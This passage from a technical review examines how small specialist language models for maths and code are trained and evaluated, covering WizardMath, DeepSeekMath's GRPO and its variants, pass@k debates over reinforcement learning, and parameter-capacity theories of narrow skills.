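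### What changed after August 2023

The first WizardMath had far less training data. According to the August 2023 version of the paper, its SFT data came from the roughly 15,000 original problems. An early version of WizardLM 70B, the same group's general chat model, wrote new step-by-step solutions, and the team kept those with the right final answer. The team also added 1,500 general conversations. It used rewritten problems only at the RL stage, after eight rounds of rewriting had expanded the 15,000 problems to 96,000. The reward was already a question score multiplied by a solution score, but ChatGPT, rather than GPT-4, marked the steps.

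Both versions of the paper report results for Llama 2 7B, so the base model doesn't explain the rise on GSM8K from 54.9% to 84.1%. Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning on the 418,000 examples, which reached 77.4% before reinforcement learning. The higher score is therefore mainly evidence that training on a large set of problems and solutions from a stronger teacher model helps.

### GRPO: comparing a model's answers with each other

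Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one 7B model, DeepSeekMath. They started from DeepSeek's 7B coding model and trained it on 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from maths web pages.

To find maths pages, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 500,000 known maths pages and 500,000 random ones, then ran it on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. If the classifier selected more than 10% of a site's pages, people reviewed the site's web addresses and marked its mathematical sections. Pages the classifier had missed in those sections were added to its training examples. After four rounds, the collection had 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens. The model was trained on the collection about 2.3 times over, similar to Code Llama's training on its code.

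SFT on 776,000 examples followed. The RL stage then used about 144,000 questions from the GSM8K and MATH part of that data. DeepSeek's innovation was in this last stage. PPO's value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward normally arrives only at the end. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

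A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in answer i gets the same advantage. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped formula, averaged over the tokens of each answer and over the G answers, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t [min(ρ_i,t × A_i, clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × D_KL].

Here |o_i| is the number of tokens in answer i, ρ_i,t is the probability ratio for its token t, and D_KL measures the drift. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04 and G to 64, so one pass through the questions would produce about 9.2 million answers.

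Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, two of them right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six of the eight were right, each right answer would get only +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones therefore have a strong effect on the model. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

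WizardMath's question score would have no effect under this formula. It multiplies every reward in the group, and therefore their standard deviation, by the same number, which cancels out.

DeepSeekMath's rewards during reinforcement learning came from a scoring model, which DeepSeek had trained on solutions labelled by whether their final answers were right. The checked answers therefore influenced DeepSeekMath indirectly, though people often describe it as having trained on them directly. Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, higher than any open model of up to 70B that the paper compared it with.

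Many later projects removed the scoring model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) bases its maths reward only on whether the final answer is correct. It links GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025. This kind of checker needs a question and a known answer, but no written solution from a teacher. Like GSM8K's marking program, though, it misses the kind of faulty reasoning that WizardMath's step scores were meant to catch.

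For software, a program can calculate the reward by comparing the model's code with a known fix. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a system that used GRPO with this kind of reward. It solved 41.0% of the problems in a human-verified set of real software bugs.

Researchers have since changed most parts of the formula. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant called DAPO, which discards any question where the model's answers are all right or all wrong. *AgentMath* (2025) drops the drift penalty so the model can explore more. It also raises the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

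Another variant, Dr. GRPO, removes two of the divisions, as *DRA-GRPO* (2025) explains. Dividing by answer length spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens. Each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, so the original formula penalises long wrong answers more lightly. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. With 64 answers to a question, the standard deviation is 0.12 if one is right and 0.50 if half are, so the division raises the weight of the first question about four times as much as that of the second. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three methods as different ways of handling that standard deviation.

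## Training experiments: what narrow data adds and what size still adds

The 7B specialists differed from Llama 2 70B in size, training data and test conditions, so their scores alone don't show how much each difference mattered. Ablations give clearer evidence, because researchers repeat a training run with one part changed or removed and compare the results.

### Rewritten questions and a general starting point

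The revised *WizardMath* tests the effect of its rewritten questions by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on the original GSM8K and MATH training problems, then repeating the training with questions from different combinations of GPT-4's rewriting rounds added. None of these runs included reinforcement learning (RL).

| Rewritten questions added | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 15.1% |
| One easier round | 71.9% | 30.3% |
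| One harder round | 73.7% | 33.4% |
| Two easier rounds | 74.5% | 34.7% |
| Two harder rounds | 77.1% | 38.6% |
| Two easier rounds and one harder | 76.6% | 40.3% |
| Three harder rounds | 78.6% | 42.5% |
| All five rounds | 81.2% | 46.2% |

A single round of harder questions produced 14 of the 21.5 points gained on GSM8K and 18 of the 31 gained on MATH. Every round also adds examples, so the gains in the table reflect both difficulty and quantity. For the same number of rounds, harder questions raised scores by 2 to 3 points more than easier ones on GSM8K and 2 to 4 more on MATH, but even one round of easier questions doubled the MATH score.

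The choice of teacher mattered less than having the extra questions. When the open model Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 at this stage, the fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 76.7% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH, compared with 82.8% and 48.1% when trained on the full GPT-4 set.

The team also tested what different parts of the RL stage contributed, using Llama 2 7B. Fine-tuning alone gave 77.4% on GSM8K and 35.6% on MATH. RL with one score for the whole solution raised these results to 79.1% and 36.8%, while scoring each step gave 81.7% and 39.9%. Adding the score for the question brought the model to its final 84.1% and 43.5%.

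Rozière and colleagues tested how much Code Llama gained from starting with a general model. They trained a second 7B model of the same design on the same mix of code and text, but started from random parameters instead of Llama 2's. Its loss at the end of training matched Code Llama 7B's at about the halfway point, 240 billion tokens earlier. The gap between the two models widened as training went on.

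Llama 2's general pretraining therefore saved about 240 billion tokens of code training. The pretraining itself took 2 trillion tokens, so it would not be worth doing for a code model alone, but Meta had already trained Llama 2 7B and could reuse it.

### Xwin-Math: one base model, more and more examples

Li and colleagues used their Xwin-Math models to study why fine-tuning helps so much. They tuned Llama 2 7B on 7,500 examples and had it answer each test problem 256 times. At least one answer was right for 97.7% of GSM8K problems and 72.0% of a 500-problem sample of MATH. On the first try, the model scored only 49.5% on GSM8K and 7.9% on the MATH sample. They concluded that the model already had strong mathematical ability and mainly lacked reliability.

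They then used GPT-4 Turbo to create more examples. It wrote a new question modelled on an existing one, tried to solve it, corrected the question if necessary, and wrote out a step-by-step solution. The generated questions were nearly as useful as real ones. With 7,500 examples of each kind, training on real questions gave scores only 0.7 points higher on GSM8K and 0.5 points higher on MATH.

The first-try score on GSM8K reached 82.6% with 960,000 synthetic examples based on that test, and the score on MATH reached 40.6% with 480,000 based on MATH. On GSM8K, each doubling of the real data from 940 to 7,500 examples added about 8 points, and each later doubling with synthetic data added about 5. On MATH, the early doublings added only 1.4 points each, while the later ones added more than 5.

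The 256-try score hardly moved as the data grew. Li and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B already had a very high 256-try score after the first 7,500 examples, and that more data greatly raised the share of the 256 answers that were right. The 7B model's 256-try score on GSM8K could rise by only 2.3 points.

A small improvement in each step of a solution can produce this kind of rise in the first-try score. If a problem takes s steps and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct solution is

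P(correct) = p^s.

With p = 0.90, a model gets a five-step problem right 59% of the time (0.90^5). With p = 0.98, it gets it right 90% of the time. Li and colleagues fitted this formula to Xwin-Math 7B's GSM8K results, using the number of steps in the official solutions:

| Training examples | Estimated accuracy per step | Implied score on a five-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 78.9% | 31% |
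| 120,000 | 89.7% | 58% |
| 960,000 | 94.2% | 74% |

GPT-4 Turbo also marked the first wrong step in the model's solutions. On average, that step came 67% of the way through with the smallest training set and 91% with the largest. Calculation errors fell faster than reasoning errors.

The formula is too simple for long problems. When Li and colleagues fitted it to the problems with the fewest steps, it overestimated the model's scores on the longest ones. They suspected that the training data had too few long solutions. Increasing the share of long solutions raised scores on the harder problems and barely changed scores on the easier ones.

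### Could the 256-try scores be luck?

The claim that Llama 2 7B already had this ability rests on two assumptions. One is that 7,500 examples are too few to teach new mathematics, so the base model could already do whatever the tuned model can. The other is that a correct answer among 256 attempts comes from correct reasoning. The marking program checks only the final answer, so with that many attempts the model could easily get one right by luck.

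If a faulty solution has a 1 in 200 chance of ending with the right answer, the chance that at least one of 256 faulty solutions does so is 1 − 0.995^256, or 72%, which happens to be the model's score on MATH. With a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be 23%. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so a rate of 1 in 200 is plausible for some problems. Luck matters less on GSM8K, where the model was right about half the time on its first try.

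*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, a measure less sensitive to luck. It is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 256, half the weight falls on τ below 0.27%, so the 256-try score mostly reflects whether a model is right about once in several hundred attempts.

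Researchers who read the solutions found fewer lucky guesses than this arithmetic allows. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 25 GSM8K problems that a base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They repeated the check on AIME 2024, a much harder American competition with whole-number answers, and found sound solutions for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a random sample of outputs.

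These checks covered newer models than Llama 2 7B. They make luck an unlikely explanation for the 97.7% on GSM8K, but the 72.0% on MATH is less certain. Even after tuning on 480,000 examples, the 7B model scored only 40.6% on MATH on the first try, closing just over half of the gap to its 256-try score.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue and colleagues tested whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They compared base models from 7B to 32B, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with the same models after RL. The rewards came from checking final answers.

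The RL models did better on a single try, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32B base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 tries. In a separate training run, the first-try score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the 256-try score fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL model solved. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

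The result is less surprising given that GRPO gets no training signal from a question if all the sampled answers are wrong, so it mostly reinforces solutions the model already finds occasionally. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms and found that the choice made little difference. With each one, the trained model's first-try score was more than 40 points below the base model's 256-try score.

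In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that pass@k gives base models credit for right answers with bad reasoning. They introduced CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if another language model also approves the chain of thought (CoT), the written working. By this measure, a 32B model trained with RL stayed ahead of its base on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was less clear on two easier maths tests, and there was none on Minerva.

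Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of solutions with sound reasoning. With a large group of answers, the average GRPO advantage of a sound solution is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ,

and that of an unsound one is −p(α − β) / σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.3 and p is 0.2. Then σ is 0.49, and sound solutions get an average advantage of +0.97 while unsound ones get −0.24. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common even though the checker sees only the answer.

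This argument conflicts with Yue and colleagues less than it may seem to. If p is zero for some question, the model produces no sound solutions for RL to reinforce. The argument explains how RL makes sound reasoning more frequent, which would also happen if RL only drew out existing ability.

The experimental half of the reply depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions. The judge that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges were no better at noticing the change, and deleting the last quarter of the reasoning made little difference either. The judge may still catch worse flaws than one wrong number in a long solution, but its approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

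Taşaltı and colleagues also found that requiring approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 for newer models. The measure therefore adds little to ordinary pass@k for newer models, even if bad reasoning inflated the base model's score in the 2025 experiment.

Another objection is that most experiments stopped too early. Wen and colleagues describe *ProRL* (2025), which trained with RL for much longer than usual and reported new patterns of reasoning. It suggested that earlier studies had used too few training steps and only one subject, but acknowledged some loss on pass@k. Wen and colleagues cite another project with statistically significant gains in pass@k for k up to 1,024, including a lasting lead on recent programming problems. This is stronger evidence against a fixed limit, because lucky guesses are so unlikely on those problems. The dispute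 continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argued that RL can go beyond the base model if training follows a curriculum.

### Distillation and code training can extend a model's reach

The dispute about RL matters little for the 2023 specialists, because most of their gains came from other methods. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RL, raised the whole pass@k curve. They tested a 7B maths model that DeepSeek had tuned on long solutions from its much larger reasoning model, R1, and it scored well above its base model however many tries both had.

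Xwin-Math was also distilled, yet more data barely changed its 256-try score. The difference may come partly from the tests, since a model that already solves nearly everything in 256 tries can't improve much. R1's solutions are also much longer than those used to train Xwin-Math, and may have taught the smaller model new ways of working.

Continued pretraining on code also seems to have added ability. The table below uses HumanEval scores from Rozière and colleagues.

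| Tries | Llama 2 7B | Code Llama 7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2% | 33.5% | 21.3 points |
| 10 | 25.2% | 59.6% | 34.4 points |
| 100 | 44.4% | 85.9% | 41.5 points |

The gap between Llama 2 7B and its code-trained version almost doubled as both models got more tries. If code training had only made the model more reliable, the gap should have narrowed, as it did in the RL experiments. Llama 2 7B might still catch up after thousands of tries, but there is no sign of it in the first hundred.

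### Specialists with no pretraining

In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) fine-tuned models with random parameters, which have no existing ability to draw out, on worked solutions to maths or programming problems. For comparison, they gave the same fine-tuning to Qwen2.5 models, which had been pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, and to models pretrained on only 10 billion tokens of general text. Each fine-tuning run used about 100 billion tokens.

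The table gives first-try scores. "Contest maths" is the average of four recent competitions, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of competitive programming problems.

| Size | Pretraining | MATH-500 | Contest maths | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 74.4% | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| 1.5B | 10 billion tokens | 70.4% | 18.8% | 29.7% |
| 1.5B | Full | 90.1% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 7B | None | 79.5% | 27.1% | 44.4% |
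| 7B | 10 billion tokens | 88.0% | 39.2% | 52.3% |
| 7B | Full | 93.6% | 47.9% | 58.7% |
| 14B | None | 79.2% | 29.0% | 51.0% |
| 14B | 10 billion tokens | 88.0% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| 14B | Full | 92.5% | 44.8% | 60.3% |

The 7B maths model with no pretraining scored 79.5% on MATH-500, while Llama 2 70B scored 13.5% on the full MATH test. Training the 7B model took about 4.2 × 10^21 operations, or 0.5% of what Llama 2 70B took, assuming six operations per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the computation that went into the teacher models and writing the solutions.

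Full pretraining still added 9 to 21 points in every pair in the table. Short pretraining closed much of that gap for the 7B and 14B models but made the 1.5B models worse. Because the short pretraining didn't specifically include maths or code, Hassid and colleagues think it helped by providing a better starting point and basic language.

These results show that fine-tuning can create mathematical skill as well as bring out existing skill, but they don't refute the Xwin-Math explanation. A set of 7,500 short solutions contains a few million tokens at most, a tiny fraction of 100 billion. Light tuning may well mostly make existing skills more reliable, while tuning on the scale of a small pretraining run teaches new ones. Hassid and colleagues note that maths and code suit this approach because they need relatively little knowledge of the world.

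### The same data for small and large models

To measure what size adds, researchers have to give the larger model the specialist's training too. The WizardMath team did this with one recipe across several base models:

| Base model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.1B | 26.4% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 58.9% | 25.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7B | 84.1% | 43.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13B | 89.7% | 50.6% |
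| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 92.8% | 58.6% |

After this training, GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, beat the untuned Llama 2 70B on both tests, even though the difference in size is much greater than between 7B and 70B. The GPT-2 models had older and smaller pretraining datasets than the Llama 2 models, so the three Llama 2 rows are the best test of size alone. In those rows, the larger model always scores higher.

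Xwin-Math gives a similar result. Llama 2 70B, tuned on the same data as the 7B model, reached 90.6% on GSM8K and 52.8% on MATH. Tuning cut its lead over the 7B model from 42 points to 8 on GSM8K, the easier test, where both models were approaching 100%. On MATH, its lead was 11 points before tuning and 12 after.

The larger model also learned from fewer examples. On MATH, Xwin-Math 70B scored 28.9% with 7,500 examples and 37.6% with 30,000. The 7B model needed 480,000 examples, 16 times as many, to reach 40.6%. Enough synthetic problems can therefore make up for some of the difference in size.

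In Code Llama too, the larger model's relative advantage grows as problems get harder. Meta trained the 7B and 34B versions on the same 500 billion tokens. On HumanEval, the 34B model scored 48.8%, about one and a half times the 7B model's 33.5%. Rozière and colleagues also tested the models on APPS, a set of harder programming problems in three levels, with five tries per problem. The 34B model solved 32.8% of the introductory problems and the 7B model 10.8%. On the competition problems, the 34B model solved 2.9%, about three and a half times the 7B model's 0.8%.

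More parameters didn't help in every experiment. In the study by Hassid and colleagues, the fully pretrained 14B model was slightly worse at maths than the 7B after the same tuning, and only 1.6 points better on LiveCodeBench v5. However, the larger model was only twice the size, not ten times, and both models were tuned on an unusually large amount of data.

### Tuning every model before comparing them

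In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt applied the same idea to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a test to choose the training data, for instance by including many maths word problems. Unlike contamination, this doesn't require the test questions, and the researchers don't regard it as cheating. But it makes scores hard to compare, because only some models have been trained on the task.

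They first compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe this kind of preparation in their reports. They fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is the test score, C is the amount of pretraining computation, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. On GSM8K, θ was 19 points.

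Then they fine-tuned every model on the same 600,000 maths examples, which included the MetaMath data. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point, which was not statistically significant. As a check, they used only older models and fine-tuned one side of the comparison on the maths examples. This created a 22-point gap between otherwise identical models, and fine-tuning both sides removed it.

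The 2023 maths comparisons had the same imbalance, because the tuned 7B model beat a version of Llama 2 70B that had not been tuned. When MetaMath tuned both sizes of Llama 2 on the same data, the 70B model scored about 16 points higher on GSM8K and 7 points higher on MATH.

After tuning, pretraining computation predicted the scores better, explaining about 96% of the variation on GSM8K instead of 90%. Computation depends on the amount of training text as well as size, so a small model can also catch up through longer general pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Meta's later Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B. The smaller model had about a ninth of the parameters, but it trained on so much more text that the two used similar amounts of computation.

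## Theory: why a small model can hold a narrow skill

When a 7B and a 70B model get the same maths training, the larger one still scores higher, but the smaller one reaches most of that score with a tenth of the parameters. One explanation researchers have offered is that skills such as solving equations need much less room in a model than facts do. Others concern whether a model can learn a narrow skill without broader training first, and whether one standard design suits every subject.

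### How much a parameter can store

Researchers measure storage in bits. One bit records a choice between two equally likely options, so recording one of 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random from lists, so a model could not work them out and had to store them. Given the lengths of the lists, one person's details take about 47 bits, not counting the name.

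Trained on biographies of invented people, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7B model can hold 14 billion bits, enough for the details of about 300 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When useless text outnumbered useful text by seven to one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each useful fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000. This suggests that narrow training helps partly because a model trained mostly on code is exposed to each useful fact about code more often, with less unrelated text taking up its capacity.

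Other methods give different figures. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. They calculated how much a trained model could shorten a compressed copy of the strings, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.78. Each total below is one of these figures multiplied by the number of parameters.

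| Source | Bits per parameter | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits | 55 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 14 billion bits | 140 billion bits |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 252 billion bits |

The totals are extrapolations; the random-string models of Morris and colleagues, for example, had fewer than 7 million parameters. But storage grew roughly in proportion to size in all three studies, so a 70B model should hold about ten times as many facts as a 7B one, whichever figure is right.

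These totals limit how much the 2023 specialists could have memorised. Code Llama 7B trained on about 209 billion distinct tokens of code. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only 0.12 bits per token, so it must have relied mostly on patterns that recur across programs. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they learned general patterns.

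For the maths specialists, however, capacity doesn't rule out memorisation. The revised WizardMath was trained on 418,000 examples, or about 209 million tokens if each example averages 500. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 15 bits and the whole set at most 3.1 billion bits. A 7B model could in principle store all of that, so only tests on new problems can rule out memorisation.

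### A skill from 13 trained parameters

If a base model nearly has a skill already, bringing it out takes hardly any storage. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained a tiny addition to them with reinforcement learning. Each weight matrix W in the model became

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ,

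where U, Σ and V come from W itself, the P matrices are random and fixed, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u change in training. Many matrices share the same few numbers, so a handful of them can adjust the whole network. With 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, the model's GSM8K score rose from 76% to 91%.

The size of that gain depends on how one tests the untrained model. Another table in the same paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, shows the model improving from 88.2% to 91.8%. The result on MATH-500 is more convincing, because training 13 parameters raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, and training every parameter raised it only to 78.2%.

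Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. SFT of 13 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K. They attribute this to SFT training a model to copy every detail of an example solution, relevant or not, whereas reinforcement learning gives feedback only on whether its answers are right. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, possibly because Qwen's pretraining had included similar problems.

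The model still relied almost entirely on its frozen parameters to solve grade-school maths problems, so the result doesn't mean that the skill fits into 26 bytes. The experiment doesn't show how many of the frozen parameters the skill needs.

### The Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) described a 3B model they had built that matched models hundreds of times its size on contest maths but trailed them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They proposed the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain why a small model can hold a narrow skill. It is based on the premise that abilities differ in how they use parameters as well as in how many they need.

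The second premise is that reasoning with checkable answers should compress into a small core, because it reuses the same few procedures: searching for a solution, testing it against the conditions, correcting errors and combining steps. A model that has learned these procedures can apply them to new problems without storing anything for each one, just as the rule for carrying digits works for every sum.

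The third premise is that open-domain knowledge does not compress in this way. You can't work out when a university was founded from the founding years of a hundred others. A model has to store each fact separately, so covering rare topics takes many parameters.

If all three are true, a well-trained small model can compete with the best large ones at maths and programming but not at general knowledge. VibeThinker-3B's scores fit this pattern. They show that 3 billion parameters are enough for a high score on those tests, but not how the need for parameters differs between reasoning and knowledge, because Xu and colleagues did not vary size while holding training fixed. Their earlier 1.5B model and the large rivals were all trained differently from VibeThinker-3B. It may have done worse on GPQA-Diamond because its training concentrated on other things.

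GPQA-Diamond is also a poor measure of stored knowledge. In Xu and colleagues' comparison table, Qwen3.5-4B scores 76.2%, six points more than VibeThinker-3B and slightly more than GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters. If the test mainly measured how many facts a model can hold, a 4B model should not score higher than a 106B one.

The hypothesis would be much weaker if increasing model size still improved reasoning as much as factual recall after models of every size had trained on the same data until they stopped improving. It would also be much weaker if better training methods let models of a fixed size recall more and more rare facts. The Llama 2 experiments already provide some evidence of the first result, because the 70B model kept a clear lead on MATH after the same training. But the 7B model may not have finished learning, since Xwin-Math 7B was still improving on MATH with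 its largest training set.

### Do facts need more parameters than procedures?

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of the premise in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. For a fixed amount of computation, a model with twice the parameters can train on only half as much text. The researchers trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine computing budgets to find the best balance between parameters and text. The best balance had more parameters for knowledge questions and more text for code.

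The training mix could have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore repeated the smallest-budget experiment with different mixes. Knowledge still favoured larger models than code did when the two had equal shares. But a bigger share of code also raised the best model size for code, so programming needs capacity too, though less than knowledge does.

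Factual recall also seems not to benefit from better training methods. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.0013 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have been about 0.0129 if the model size needed for factual recall had shrunk as fast as it has for other abilities.

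Li dropped any question that a less capable reference model got right and a more capable one got wrong, which builds some of the correlation with size into the test. It is less clear how this filtering would hide an improvement over time.

Researchers can separate storage from computation by using looped models, which pass their input through the same layers several times and so do more computation with the same parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeated the invented-biographies test on models of 1 to 40 million parameters. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter with either one pass or four, so looping did not increase their capacity for facts. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), looped models did about as well on simple reasoning tasks as ordinary models with the same total depth and several times the parameters, but they were worse at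 memorisation.

A model that writes out its working does more computation per answer, since every extra token requires another run through the network. This can make up for some of a small model's missing parameters and may be part of how small specialists succeed, but extra steps can't supply a fact the model never stored.

Arithmetic, however, is hard to classify as purely reasoning. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a 7B model used for only a few texts. They estimated how sharply the loss, averaged over ordinary text, responds to changes in different combinations of parameters. The response is weaker for combinations that serve a few memorised passages than for those that many texts rely on. When they removed the combinations with weak effects, the model recited much less of its training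 text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or at finding facts in a passage it was given.

Arithmetic therefore seems to rely on specialised parts of the model, as factual recall does. Those parts could still be small. But word problems like those in GSM8K need both arithmetic and reasoning, so the ability to solve them is unlikely to depend on just one small part.

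### Skills that depend on other skills

A skill can be small enough to fit in a model and still be hard to learn. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) showed this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with an artificial task. The network receives a string of 64 zeros and ones, plus four switches. Each switch selects its own four positions in the string, and the network must report whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches are on, it must do this for all 16 positions together.

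Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks had learned the combined task, most of them within 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, none learned it in 2 billion examples, although this gave them five times as many examples of that task as the mixture did.

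The simple tasks probably help because they provide intermediate results. A network that can already tell odd from even for each group of four positions only has to combine four answers. Without those answers, it has to find all 16 positions at once, which gets exponentially harder as the number of positions grows. Depth also helped, as only 19 of 40 networks learned the combined task when they had one hidden layer instead of two.

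On this account, large general models may be good at narrow tasks partly because broad data taught them the simpler skills first. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their task is contrived and that narrow training works well in many real domains. Hassid and colleagues' 7B maths model, which had no pretraining, is an example. Worked solutions in a single subject may still teach a wide range of simpler skills, because a hard solution contains many easy steps.

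### Cutting a skill out of a larger network

If a general model kept its programming skill in one set of neurons, developers could delete the rest and have a small specialist. Michaud and colleagues first tested this on networks that had learned two separate tasks, each made up of simpler ones. They deleted neurons that mattered little for one task, then retrained the network briefly on that task. Often the network could still partly do the other task, because the two tasks shared neurons, to a degree that varied between networks. Extra training with a penalty on the number of neurons in use separated the tasks and removed the unwanted one.

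They then pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python. Deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, after a little more training. The Python skill was evidently not in a separate group of neurons, or at least not one that their method could find.

Pruning still took much less data to produce a small Python model of a given size and loss than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from Llama-3.1-8B. So the pruned network kept something useful even though nobody had chosen which parts to keep. Michaud and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model size. They also did not test what else the pruned models could do, so it isn't clear how narrow they had become.

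Code Llama 7B and WizardMath 7B have all the parameters of Llama 2 7B, but with different values. Keeping every parameter avoided the risk of removing whatever simpler skills the model had, though it also kept a lot of knowledge that programming or maths doesn't need.

### Designs tuned to one subject

All the 2023 specialists also kept Llama 2's or Mistral's standard design. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, studied whether a model with a different design would learn a narrow subject better. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some patterns more easily. Much of it comes from the network's activation functions, the simple curves that transform numbers between layers. Normally every model uses the same standard curve.

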